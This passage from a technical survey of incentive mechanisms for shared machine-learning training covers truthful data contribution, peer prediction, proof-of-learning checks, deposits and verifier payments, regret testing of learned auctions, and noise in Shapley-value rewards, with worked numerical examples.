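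The example with 25 laboratories shows why. If the other 24 might all submit invented data, a laboratory can be sure of doing as well as it would alone only by taking 100 measurements itself. That costs 1.00, half of its stand-alone penalty, even if the others turn out to be honest. Likewise, a dominant strategy has to include taking 100 measurements, because that is the best response to 24 liars.

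The noise scheme gives these laboratories a penalty of 0.74. With 100 laboratories, its penalty would be at most 0.40, while the limit for a dominant-strategy scheme would still be 1.00.

Clinton and colleagues also prove that, for some costs, the total penalty in every Nash equilibrium of every mechanism exceeds the benchmark by a factor that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. No mechanism can therefore improve on their worst-case efficiency guarantee by more than a constant factor.

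This kind of loss can arise when only one contributor can collect some type of data. Suppose 100 hospitals need records of a rare disease, only one can collect them, and the other 99 offer it data that it needs in return. Under the efficient plan, that one hospital collects ten times as many records as it would for its own use. But nobody can check the extra records, so it has no reason to collect them. The hospitals' total penalty for this type of data is then about five times the minimum.

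### Contributors who compete

Competing firms may have reason to harm one another, unlike laboratories that only want a good estimate. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023) study firms that each send the average of their data to a server, which returns the average of what they sent. A firm's reward is its rivals' average squared error minus $\lambda$ times its own squared error, so $\lambda$ measures how much the firm cares about its own accuracy.

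A firm can add noise or a bias to what it sends and then subtract the effect of that change from the server's answer. It can also protect itself by giving extra weight to its own data. As long as a firm gives any weight to the server's answer, its rivals gain by adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone's manipulation is finite. They conclude that firms cannot benefit from collaborating unless the rules change.

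Their first solution is a fee equal to $C$ times the squared distance between a firm's submission and the overall average. The server divides each firm's fee equally among the others. Suppose there are five firms, $C$ is 0.1, and one firm adds noise with a variance of 100. This raises each rival's squared error by 100/25 = 4, which is the firm's gain. But it also raises the firm's expected net payment by 0.1 × 100 × 15/25 = 6, so adding noise does not pay. With $N$ firms, honesty is a Nash equilibrium if

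$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2 - 1},$$

which is 1/15 in this case.

If everyone is honest, each firm's expected net payment is zero. Joining is then ex ante individually rational for groups of three or more if $\lambda$ exceeds $N/(N-1)^2$, which is about 0.31 for five firms. Below this threshold, firms care too little about their own accuracy to join, because joining also helps their rivals.

The formula expresses money and errors in the same units. If a rival's error were worth twice as much to a firm, $C$ would have to double. The coordinator therefore needs to know roughly how much each firm would gain from its rivals' errors, and a firm that would gain more than expected may still benefit from lying.

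Dorner and colleagues also offer a solution without money, in which the server adds more noise to its answer if a firm's submission is far from the average. The proof in earlier versions of the paper contained an error, which was found during an attempt to use a language model to formalise the results in Lean, a proof-checking language. A firm could ignore the server's answer, which made the noise harmless to it, and then send unlimited noise to ruin its rivals' estimates.

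The corrected theorem assumes that every firm gives the server's answer at least a minimum weight. A larger $C$ lowers this minimum but also adds more noise to honest firms' answers. With five firms and $\lambda = 1$, a $C$ of 0.1 works only if firms give their own data less than about 25% of the weight. An honest firm's expected squared error is then 27% of what it would be alone. Raising $C$ to 1 raises the limit to 82%, but it also raises this error to 60%.

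For models trained over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues charge the fee in each one. They prove that a high enough fee can keep the noise that firms add below any chosen level, but the proof covers only random noise that firms plan in advance. They also trained models on handwritten characters and on tweets, with a third of the contributors adding noise. When the fee was high enough, those contributors did best by adding almost none.

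### A market with buyers

In these schemes, contributors want the result for themselves. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) instead considers contributors who only want money and buyers who only want an estimate. A broker decides how much data to collect, sells different amounts to different buyers and passes all the revenue on to the contributors.

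If contributors were honest, the broker would buy everything from the cheapest one. But a sole supplier could invent all the data, so the broker also buys a single measurement from the second-cheapest contributor. The further apart the two contributors' averages are, the less buyers pay and the less the contributors receive. If one contributor is honest, lying by the other can only widen the expected gap, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. The discount for data that look unreliable also helps make buying individually rational.

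This check costs very little. The paper proves that in any equilibrium of any mechanism, profit is lower than the maximum possible with honest contributors by at least the difference between the two lowest costs per measurement. The proposed mechanism's loss is only slightly above this minimum. With costs of 0.033 and 0.066, the minimum loss is 0.033, the extra cost of buying one measurement from the second contributor instead of the first. The paper also proves that, as in the collaborative version, no useful dominant-strategy mechanism exists.

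The two contributors can defeat such a small check by colluding. If they agree on an average in advance, they can invent all the data at no cost, and buyers will pay the highest price for it.

### Peer prediction for labels

Peer prediction applies the same idea to labels, ratings and other reports that the coordinator cannot verify. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 to pay people for ratings according to how well each rating helps predict other people's. Faltings surveys the field in *Game-Theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information* (2022).

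Suppose two inspectors independently label ten circuit boards as sound or faulty.

| | B reports "sound" | B reports "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| A reports "sound" | 6 | 1 |
| A reports "faulty" | 1 | 2 |

The contributors agree on eight boards out of ten. If the coordinator paid them for each agreement, they would earn more by labeling every board "sound" without looking at it.

Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues introduced in 2016, removes the reward for agreement that would have occurred by chance. The coordinator first finds which pairs of labels appear together more often than they would if the inspectors' reports were unrelated. Each inspector reports "sound" on 70% of boards, so unrelated reports would both be "sound" on 49%, compared with 60% in the table. Both would be "faulty" on 9%, compared with 20%, and each mixed pair would occur on 21%, compared with 10%. Only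 the matching pairs appear more often than they would by chance, so the coordinator rewards matching labels.

To calculate a payment, the coordinator picks a board at random and awards 1 point if the inspectors' labels for it match. It then picks two other boards and deducts 1 point if A's label for one matches B's label for the other. If the table's figures are long-run frequencies, honest inspectors expect 0.80 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.22 points.

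The next table shows the expected score for different strategies if the coordinator always rewards matching labels.

| Strategy | Match on the same board | Match on different boards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Only A is honest, B always reports "sound" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Both always report "sound" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Only A is honest, B swaps the labels | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.22 |
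| Both swap the labels | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Both copy the same classifier | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Constant reports earn nothing, but they can still be an equilibrium. If A always reports "sound", its labels contain no information about the boards, so B scores zero whether or not it inspects them. Inspecting takes effort, so B is better off not inspecting either.

If all the inspectors swap the labels, that is also an equilibrium, and it pays as well as honesty. An inspector who went back to honest labels while the others kept swapping would score −0.22. The coordinator cannot detect the swap from the reports, because the pattern of agreement is the same. It would need outside information, such as a few boards it checked itself.

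The last row assumes that a free image classifier labels 70% of the boards as sound. Inspectors who copy it agree on every board and earn nearly twice as much as honest ones, however inaccurate the classifier is. Proofs for peer prediction exclude this case by assuming that the inspectors' errors are independent given the true label. As Dorner and colleagues note, Waggoner and Chen proved in 2014 that peer prediction elicits common knowledge rather than truth.

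Individual rationality depends on the size of the payments. If inspecting a board costs 1 cent of effort, the coordinator has to pay at least 1/0.22 ≈ 4.5 cents per point for honest inspectors to break even on average. An honest inspector can still lose money on a single board, because its score can be −1.

### Correlated agreement for model updates

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, point out that correlated agreement can reward swapped labels when the coordinator has to learn from the reports themselves which pairs to reward. Suppose A is honest and B swaps the labels. "Sound" from A then usually appears with "faulty" from B, so the coordinator concludes that mixed pairs indicate good work, and B receives the full 0.22 points for reversed labels.

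Their alternative, released in May 2026, always rewards matching reports and never estimates which pairs go together. This is the rule in the table above, where a lone swapper scores −0.22. The coordinator can also compute payments faster, because it does not have to collect everyone's reports first.

The rule requires every label to be positively correlated with itself and negatively correlated with every other label. This condition can fail if contributors often confuse two labels. Suppose one labeller reports "wolf" while another reports "husky" 2 percentage points more often than chance, and the same is true of the reverse pair. Two labellers who agreed to call both animals "husky" would then raise their expected score by 0.04. The original version of correlated agreement avoids this problem by rewarding the wolf–husky pair as well.

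Witt and colleagues prove that, when their condition holds, the only strategies that pay as well as honesty are those in which everyone relabels in the same way. They exclude these by assuming an honest majority. With two equally common labels, an honest contributor that makes mistakes at a rate of $\alpha$, as the other honest ones do, has an expected score of

$$(1 - 2\lambda)\left[\tfrac{1}{2} - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\right],$$

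where $\lambda$ is now the share of contributors who swap labels. This is positive as long as $\lambda$ is below one-half. At an error rate of 10%, honest contributors score 0.32 if everyone is honest, 0.064 if 40% swap labels and −0.064 if 60% do.

As more contributors swap labels, individual rationality can therefore fail well before incentive compatibility does. If 40% swap, honesty still pays more than swapping, but only a fifth of what it pays when everyone is honest. Payments that had just covered an honest contributor's effort would now leave that contributor with a loss, and if honest contributors left, the honest majority would shrink. One participant could also create a false majority by entering under many identities.

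Witt and colleagues apply the rule to federated learning by treating each parameter of the model as a separate labelling task. A contributor's "label" is whether its update raises or lowers that parameter. If all the contributors have the same public dataset, the coordinator can compare their models' predictions on it instead.

Tests of the rule used updates to language models for general, financial, medical and coding tasks. Honest contributors earned between about 0.21 and 0.45 on average, while those who reversed the direction of every change earned between about −0.37 and −0.46. Contributors who sent zeros or random numbers earned about nothing. Sending an old update reduced the reward, and replacing a quarter of an update with random values roughly halved it. No dishonest strategy tested earned more than honesty, but the contributors had similar data, the tests compared each strategy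 with an honest peer, and they did not include contributors who colluded.

Uneven data reduce the reward for honesty. Witt and colleagues divided handwritten digits among five contributors. Their condition held for every pair even in the most uneven division, but honest contributors then earned only 0.039. If one contributor has seen only cats and another only dogs, each will give the same label to nearly everything, and both will earn about zero. The rule therefore pays little for rare data that nobody else can confirm, even if those data would improve the model most.

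### Combining truthfulness with fair shares

Comparing two contributors directly can also be unfair. Some peer-prediction rules pay both the same because agreement is mutual, even if one supplies far more information. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, also from May 2026, instead combines a hidden test set with the Shapley value. In an example where two contributors hold 400 and 300 data points, direct comparison pays them equally, while this method pays them 0.098 and 0.066, respectively.

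The value of a group's data is

$$v(D) = \log p(T \mid D) - \log p(T),$$

where $T$ is a test set that the contributors have not seen. This measures how much more probable the model considers the test results after learning from the data $D$. The coordinator calculates $v$ for every group of contributors and pays each one its Shapley value.

The logarithm gives contributors a reason to be honest. Suppose that a contributor's data imply an 80% chance that a machine in the test set will work. If the model predicts 80%, its expected score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. If the contributor submitted extra copies of its data and raised the prediction to 95%, the expected score would fall to −0.64. If it added noise and lowered the prediction to 60%, the score would fall to −0.59. Ordinary accuracy does not penalize such distortions as long as the model's most likely outcome stays the same.

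The proof requires the contributors to agree on a statistical model and to believe that the test set fits it. Because Shapley payments also depend on predictions from combined data, each contributor has to believe that the others' data are genuine, so honesty is only a Nash equilibrium. The proof also assumes that nobody enters under several identities. It covers data that contributors already hold, and does not show that the payments cover the cost of collecting those data.

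If the coordinator has no test set, it can set aside part of each contributor's data and use it to test the others' data. A contributor's payment must not depend on its own test data, because it could then raise its payment by submitting data whose two parts predict each other well. Removing that dependence preserves the incentive to be honest but slightly weakens the fairness guarantee, since contributors are no longer all tested on the same data.

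If a coordinator with a limited budget scales payments according to the highest Shapley value, a contributor's submission can affect the scale, and the proof no longer holds. The coordinator can instead fix the scale in advance and cap the payments. But in one experiment, a contributor who submitted three copies of its data could reach the cap, as an honest one did, so honesty was no longer strictly better.

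The experiments included data on heart disease and on the output of a power plant, mostly with three contributors. One contributor tried withholding half of its data, copying it, adding noise to it or mixing in mislabelled examples. It earned the most by being honest in the main tests, but some of these strategies did better when the test set contained a lot of noise.

In the version without a separate test set, mixing in mislabelled examples also reduced the other two contributors' payments, because the coordinator tested their data against those examples. The dishonest contributor lost money too, so someone who cared only about their own payment would have no reason to do this, but a competitor might accept the loss in order to hurt the others.

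## Random checks and deposits when contributors supply computation

Contributors who supply only computing power are easier to check than those who supply data. The coordinator provides the starting model, the data and the training settings, so it can repeat the job and compare the results. Repeating every job would save the coordinator no computation, so coordinators usually check jobs at random and keep the deposit of anyone who fails.

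Suppose a job pays $r$ and costs the contributor $c$, the deposit is $d$, and the coordinator checks with probability $q$. Honest work earns $r - c$. A contributor who skips the work and returns a made-up result keeps $r$ if nobody checks and loses $d$ if somebody does, so it expects $(1-q)r - qd$, or $r - q(r+d)$. Honesty is at least as good as skipping when

$$q(r + d) \ge c,$$

and joining pays when $r \ge c$, provided that $c$ includes whatever the machines could have earned elsewhere.

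Now suppose that checks wrongly reject a fraction $f$ of honest work. An honest contributor then expects to lose $qf(r+d)$, and the two conditions become

$$q(1-f)(r+d) \ge c \quad \text{(IC)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r - qf(r+d) \ge c \quad \text{(IR)}.$$

The table shows what a contributor expects to gain when the job costs 10 and the coordinator checks one job in five.

| Payment | Deposit | False rejections | Honest work | Skipping |
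|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88 | 0 | 2 | −8 |
| 12 | 88 | 20% | −2 | −8 |
| 12 | 38 | 20% | 0 | 2 |
| 13 | 57 | 20% | 0.2 | −1 |

In the second row, a contributor still does better by being honest than by cheating, but does better still by not taking part. Cutting the deposit to 38 lets honest contributors break even, but it also makes cheating profitable. A larger deposit can therefore preserve incentive compatibility but violate individual rationality.

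The check rate and the deposit affect both conditions only through $q(r+d)$, so a coordinator can halve the check rate if it doubles $r+d$. Combining the conditions gives $r \ge c/(1-f)$, a minimum of 12.5 here, and no check rate or deposit can make up for a lower payment.

Even when both conditions are met, individual rationality holds only on average. With a deposit of 88 and a false-rejection rate of 5%, an honest contributor expects to gain 1 per job but loses 98 on one job in a hundred.

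### Why honest work fails a check

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and different processor models split them differently.

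These differences grow during training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, trained an image classifier twice from the same starting point with the same data in the same order. The two final models were 96% as far apart as two models trained from different starting points with different data orders. Software settings meant to make training repeatable reduced this only to 57% and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. But when Jia and colleagues repeated single steps from saved copies of the model, the difference was only about 0.1%.

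Proof-of-learning checks short segments of a training run. The contributor saves the model at regular intervals and records which data was used. A checker repeats the segments in which the model changed most and accepts them if the results are close enough to the saved models.

Cheaters can exploit both the tolerance and the predictable choice of segments. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, concluded that proving such a scheme secure against every attack would first require solving hard open problems in learning theory.

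*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to deal with rounding differences. Coordinators can make every machine add in the same order, or they can measure how much honest results vary and set the tolerance to match. A third option is to score updates by how much they improve the model. This does not require a fixed computation, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) note in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*.

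### Incentive security

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) aim to make cheating unprofitable rather than to catch every cheat. The coordinator fixes the random seeds that determine the data order. The contributor divides the job into stages and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model after each one. The checker then chooses random stages to repeat, and the contributor forfeits the whole payment if any of them fails the check.

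If contributors do not compete to finish first, checking one random stage of every job is enough to make skipping stages unprofitable, even without a deposit. A contributor who skips a tenth of the stages saves a tenth of the job's cost but has a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole payment, and the payment is larger than the cost.

Zhao and colleagues designed the scheme for a blockchain that pays only the first contributor to finish, so skipping work also helps a cheater get paid. Suppose the reward is twice the training cost, and a contributor's chance of finishing first falls steadily from 100% if it skips all the work to 37% if it skips none. The scheme's theorems then require trusted checkers to check 16 of 1,000 stages if there is no deposit, or two if the deposit equals the reward.

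In tests on two small image tasks, checking 50 of 1,000 stages took each checker 6.1% of the training time. The design uses five checkers, so the total is about 31%.

The proofs assume that honest work always passes. Zhao and colleagues suggest handling rounding differences with high precision and a very small tolerance, but they ran their experiments on a single computer, so their results give little evidence of how often honest work would fail on different hardware.

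### Hiring two contributors for the same job

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning. The client gives the same job to at least two contributors and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee compares fingerprints of their saved models to find the first training step where they diverged, and then the first operation within that step. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The client gets the right answer if at least one contributor is honest.

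Comparing contributors' results works only if honest contributors get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order of additions. The library prevents false rejections caused by differences between supported machines, but it slows training and so far handles only jobs that fit on one processor. A language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer to train on a data-centre processor and 374% longer on an older one with less memory. With two contributors, the total computation on the faster processor is therefore about 3.3 times that of ordinary training. Cryptographic proofs of correct training would need only one contributor, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

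They leave payments to future work, but the choice of payments affects incentive compatibility. Suppose both contributors take the same shortcut, such as training on only the first tenth of the data. Their results match, so each collects 12 at little cost. If one of them switched to honest work, it would win the dispute but would still have spent 10. The switch pays only if the winner receives a bonus, for example from the loser's deposit, that exceeds what the shortcut saved.

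### How often honest work fails

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, take the other approach and measure how much honest results differ. They repeated training segments on ten types of graphics processor and compared gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step changes the model. A contributor's work passes if its gradients differ from the checker's by no more than three times the largest differences seen between honest runs during calibration.

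The test caught every shortcut tried in the experiments, including dropping a tenth of each batch of data and computing at lower precision. The experiments also included attempts to steer a language model towards chosen wrong answers while staying within the tolerance. With saved copies of the model 2,000 steps apart, these attempts always succeeded against a distance rule like the one in proof-of-learning, and never against this test. Having a committee of five check 5% of the run added 14.3% to the computation, not counting calibration.

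When Su and colleagues reused a tolerance on a different dataset, model section, input length or processor, the check wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average and 1.1% in the worst case. A contributor fails the whole job if any checked segment fails. With 25 checked segments, as in their recommended setting, 1.4% of honest jobs would therefore fail on average and 24% in the worst case, if failures are independent. Su and colleagues assume that 0.5% of honest jobs fail.

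Their IC condition also allows for a contributor who gains something from corrupting the model, such as a hidden backdoor worth $V$. In the notation used above, it is

$$q(1-f)(r+d) \ge c + (1-q)V.$$

If $V$ is 100 in the example with a payment of 12, the deposit must rise from 38 to 438 even without false rejections. Honest contributors would then lose money on average if checks rejected more than about 2% of their work.

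For one fine-tuning job, Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of $493 if the committee checks 5% of the run and $2,436 if it checks 1%. At their assumed false-rejection rate, an honest contributor would expect to lose about $2.50 of the smaller deposit or $12 of the larger one. Individual rationality would require the payment to cover that loss as well as the cost of training, but Su and colleagues do not impose this condition.

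### Deposits that shrink

The conditions above assume that a full deposit is at stake in every job. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies services that run trained models, where operators answer many queries against one deposit and lose only part of it each time they are caught cheating.

Suppose cheating saves an operator 10 per job, the deposit is 100, one job in five is checked at random, and an operator caught cheating loses half of the remaining deposit. At first, the expected penalty for cheating is 10, which equals the saving. After the operator has been caught once, the deposit is only 50, so the expected penalty falls to 5 and cheating becomes profitable.

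Shang and colleagues estimate from the published settings of three such services that persistent cheating would add between 1.5% and 8.2% to an operator's earnings. Confiscating the whole deposit at the first failed check removes this gain, but an honest operator would then lose the whole deposit after one false rejection. Requiring operators to top up the deposit before continuing would presumably also remove the gain.

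### Paying the checkers

In the first example, checking one job in five by repeating it adds an average of 2 to the cost of each job, even when every contributor is honest. Su and colleagues specify how the committee is compensated when a job fails, but not who pays it when a job passes. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes another service for running models, proposes funding small random audits from usage fees and sharing forfeited deposits among those who dispute and verify results.

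Forfeited deposits are an unreliable source of income for checkers. If a checker spends 10 to repeat a job and receives the deposit of 88 when it catches a cheat, checking pays only if at least about 11% of jobs are fraudulent. If the deposit deters cheating, the checker does better by reporting "pass" without repeating the job, and contributors can then cheat safely. If the test wrongly rejects 20% of honest jobs, the checker can expect to collect 17.6 from each honest job it checks, so it has little reason to want a more accurate test.

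A flat fee does not solve the problem either, because a checker who does nothing also receives it. Zhao and colleagues call this the verifier's dilemma. They prove that if checking is costly and checkers can report only "pass" or "fail", no payment rule has an equilibrium in which contributors and checkers are all honest with certainty.

One solution gives checkers something to find in honest work. The contributor secretly trains some stages, say 20%, with one of two alternative random seeds. These stages are just as useful for training, but a checker can identify them only by repeating them. Before the check, the contributor publishes a fingerprint of the list of marked stages, which prevents the contributor from changing the list later. Having two alternative seeds stops checkers from reporting a mark just because the normal seed fails to reproduce a stage.

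Suppose that repeating a stage costs 1, identifying a mark correctly earns 11, and a wrong report costs 22. The 20% of stages that are marked need a second attempt, so a diligent checker repeats 1.2 stages on average per stage examined and earns 0.2 × 11 − 1.2 = 1. A checker who reports every stage as normal loses 0.2 × 22 = 4.4. Honest checking is therefore profitable even if nobody cheats. With these numbers, the theorem guarantees this as long as at most about 3% of contributors are dishonest and at most two of the five checkers collude.

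Paying checkers for the marks they find raises the cost of checking above the 6.1% figure. The design requires a reward of more than 11 per mark when 20% of stages are marked. If five checkers each examine 50 stages of a 1,000-stage job, they find about 50 marks in total and receive more than 550, which is over half the cost of the training. Examining ten stages each would reduce the payment to about 11% of that cost. In the tests without competing contributors, ten were enough to make cheating unprofitable for anyone who skipped more than a tenth of the work.

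## Tests by simulated contributors

Many reward schemes are too complicated for a complete proof, so researchers simulate contributors and calculate what they would gain. To test IR, they usually assume a cost for each contributor, compute an equilibrium and compare each contributor's utility with its outside option. Or they let contributors leave when they would do better alone, and count how many stay. To test IC, they try a list of lies and check whether a contributor would gain from any of them.

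The assumed costs can determine the result. If a scheme pays 12 per job and the simulated contributors have costs between 8 and 11, all of them will join. If their costs are spread evenly between 8 and 16, half will stay out.

### Searching for a profitable lie

A contributor's regret is the most it could gain by replacing its honest report $b_i^*$ with any other report:

$$\text{regret}_i = \max_{b_i} u_i(b_i, b_{-i}) - u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}).$$

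If regret is zero for every possible cost and every set of reports by the others, the mechanism is dominant-strategy IC.

Suppose the coordinator in the earlier labelling auction buys two batches and pays each winner its own bid. The firm with a cost of 5 faces rival bids of 3, 8 and 12. If it bids its true cost, it wins but makes no profit.

| Bid | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7.99 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
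| Gain compared with honesty | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2.99 | 0 |

The firm could gain almost 3 by bidding just under 8, but a search over the bids 4, 5, 6 and 12 finds a gain of only 1. A search therefore gives a lower bound on regret, which can rise but not fall as more bids are tried.

A fine grid works well when a contributor reports one number. In this example, testing bids spaced 0.01 apart would find a gain of at least 2.99. But a firm that bids on ten items, with 1,000 possible bids for each, has $10^{30}$ combinations, which is too many to test.

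Researchers therefore often use gradient ascent, which starts from a random report and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that increases the gain. This method can also miss the best lie. In the auction above, a search starting from a bid of 5 and taking 300 steps of 0.001 reaches only 5.30. A search starting from 9 never moves, because small changes to a losing bid do not change the gain. Large steps can move the bid from just below 8 to just above it.

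### Mechanisms learned by minimising regret

Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning*, train neural networks to design auctions for selling several items. Economists have not fully solved this problem even for two bidders and two items. The main network, RegretNet, uses the bids to compute who gets each item and what each bidder pays. Training increases revenue and penalises regret.

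RegretNet satisfies IR by design, because it never charges bidders more than the value they report for what they expect to receive, but it is only approximately IC. A second network, RochetNet, is exactly IC but handles only one bidder. It learns a fixed menu and gives the bidder whichever option is best according to the bidder's report, so lying can't get the bidder a better one.

Dütting and colleagues measure RegretNet's regret as an average over 10,000 random sets of bidders' values. An average of 0.001 could mean that every bidder can gain 0.001, or that one in a thousand can gain 1.

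Even a small average regret can have a large effect on revenue. If one bidder values each of two items at a random amount between 0 and 1, no auction that is both IC and IR can earn more than 0.550 on average. In *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested a later network called RegretFormer, which earned 0.575 with a regret of only 0.0017. It could exceed the maximum because it was not exactly IC and its revenue was calculated as if the bidder were honest.

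You and colleagues also searched for better lies than earlier researchers had found. They changed the bid on one item at a time, trying 1,000 values for each, and then started gradient ascent from the best of these lies. The table shows their results for three bidders and ten items.

| Network | Regret with the original search | Regret with the new search |
|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
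| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretFormer's original test used one random starting point, while RegretNet's used 1,000. But extra computation alone was not enough to reveal the larger regret. A search with RegretNet's settings found a regret of only 0.011 in RegretFormer, while one with ALGnet's settings, which used fewer starting points but much smaller steps, found 0.144.

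For ALGnet, lying about just one item gained 0.0022 on average, so the original figure of 0.0016 for all possible lies must have been too low. The new figures are also lower bounds, although they closely matched the results of exhaustive search in auctions small enough for it.

Some methods can check a whole range of bids instead of a sample. Dütting and colleagues cite work on certifying that learned auctions are strategy-proof. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports that verification by mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, took 21 to 100 minutes for a set of ten auctions. Shared training is much harder to check this way, because a contributor's report may be a whole dataset or a model update with millions of numbers.

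### Simulated clients who opt out

In Yashwanth and colleagues' scheme, the server adjusts the weight of each client's update to keep as many clients as possible. They tested it on image classification with 10 or 20 simulated clients, and on average 51% to 54% of clients took part in each round. Ordinary federated averaging kept less than 12% under a similar opt-out rule, because its first shared model was often worse than the clients' own. Clients rejected that model, which left the server with fewer updates and made the next model even worse.

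The scheme clearly improves participation, but it does not guarantee individual rationality. In a typical round, nearly half the clients preferred their own model to the shared one. The clients also made their decisions using the shared model's predicted accuracy. When they judged the actual model in one test, participation fell from 53% to 40%.

Simulated clients who opted out were also more helpful than real ones might be, because they kept reporting their requirements to the server, which continued to use their last update.

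The scheme's advantage over other methods depended on how clients decided whether to stay. With a different threshold, it kept 44% of clients in one setting and 33% in another, compared with 43% and 5% for federated averaging that began with five compulsory rounds.

Clients in these simulations care only about accuracy. Yashwanth and colleagues leave out the costs of computing and bandwidth, so any improvement in accuracy is enough to keep a client in. They include costs only in a separate calculation of what an auction would have to pay for the same participation, where they assume that clients' bids are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5.

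Yashwanth and colleagues tested only one lie, in which all clients exaggerated their thresholds together. Participation fell from 53% to 40% when clients added 5% to their thresholds, and to 1.3% when they added 10%. The researchers do not claim that the scheme is IC, but they reason that if one client gained by exaggerating, every client would do it and all would lose. The same reasoning would rule out free-riding, since everyone loses if nobody supplies data, yet each of the five clinics still gains by supplying less. A test of Nash IC would need one client to exaggerate while the others stayed honest.

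### Simulated clients who lie

*MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) pays clients according to their contribution, speed and reliability. The server checks whether each client's speed matches its claimed computing power. It also treats unusual updates as a sign that a client has broken the rules on adding noise for privacy. It removes clients whose reliability score is too low.

Most of the tests had 100 clients, ten of them programmed to misreport their computing power or break the privacy rules. When clients had similar data, the server removed all ten liars and no honest clients. It was less accurate when their data differed, especially in a test that used census records to predict income:

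| Minimum reliability score | Liars who stayed (of 10) | Honest clients removed (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 10.0 |

These are averages over repeated runs. A rule strict enough to remove every liar also removes some honest clients, just as a check can fail contributors whose computations are correct.

The costs are calculated by multiplying the clients' reported use of computing resources by a constant that makes the costs comparable in size to the rewards. The choice of constant therefore affects whether a reward appears to cover a client's costs. The calculation includes no electricity price or outside option, and it uses the reported figure even if a client lies about its resources.

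Madabushi and colleagues found that reliable clients had higher average utility than unreliable ones. But regret compares one client's utility from honesty with the same client's utility from lying, so a difference between two groups does not measure it. The simulated liars also followed a script, whereas a more careful liar could exaggerate by slightly less than the small discrepancy the server tolerates.

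The tests also included four attacks on clients' privacy or the shared model, but measured only the damage, not whether the attacker gained. Madabushi and colleagues say in their introduction that the scheme ensures individual rationality and truthfulness, but acknowledge at the end of the paper that they have not yet developed formal guarantees of incentive compatibility.

### Noise in contribution scores

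Payment formulas such as the Shapley value treat a model's value as a known number. But training twice on the same data can produce models with different accuracy, because the starting settings and the order of the data are random.

Suppose two hospitals have equally good data, and a model trained on either dataset averages 0.80 accuracy. In one run, hospital A's model scores 0.81, B's scores 0.79 and the joint model scores 0.90. The Shapley value gives A 0.46 and B 0.44. If each hospital's costs are equivalent to 0.45, the payments cover them on average, but B loses money in this run.

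In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) estimated the values of 20 training images five times, changing only the random seed, and compared the rankings. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Shapley values, so a ranking from one run was almost useless for predicting the next. Five of the images had wrong labels, but their scores overlapped heavily with those of the correctly labelled ones.

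In Wang and Jia's tests, the Banzhaf value, described earlier as a remedy for copying, kept rankings more consistent. They also prove that it tolerates larger errors than any similar rule before two clearly different data points can switch order.

The Banzhaf value is less sensitive to measurement error than the Shapley value because it weights all groups equally. With ten contributors, there are 512 groups that a given contributor could join, and the Shapley value gives a tenth of the total weight to the empty group. If the contributor's measured addition to each group has an independent error of the same size, the error in its Shapley value is about 3.4 times the error in its Banzhaf value. Banzhaf payments don't add up to the full value, which matters for dividing a fixed payment but not for ranking data.

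Averaging over repeated training runs also reduces noise, but it can take a lot of computation. Suppose that removing a contributor lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Measuring the contributor's effect with a standard error of 0.05 points would take 200 pairs of runs. Coordinators can try to save computation by evaluating only a random sample of groups, but this adds another source of error.

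Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, simulated more than 20,000 federated training runs with three or five clients. Changing only the rule for combining updates could shift a client's share by up to 50% of the total reward. Clients would therefore have a reason to argue for whichever rule pays them most, and proofs of incentive compatibility usually leave out this kind of strategic behaviour.

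Geimer and colleagues found that when clients held nearly equal amounts of data, an equal split was closer to the clients' shares of the data than the estimates from any of the eight rules. With ordinary averaging, the largest error in any client's estimated share averaged about 6 to 10 percentage points across runs.

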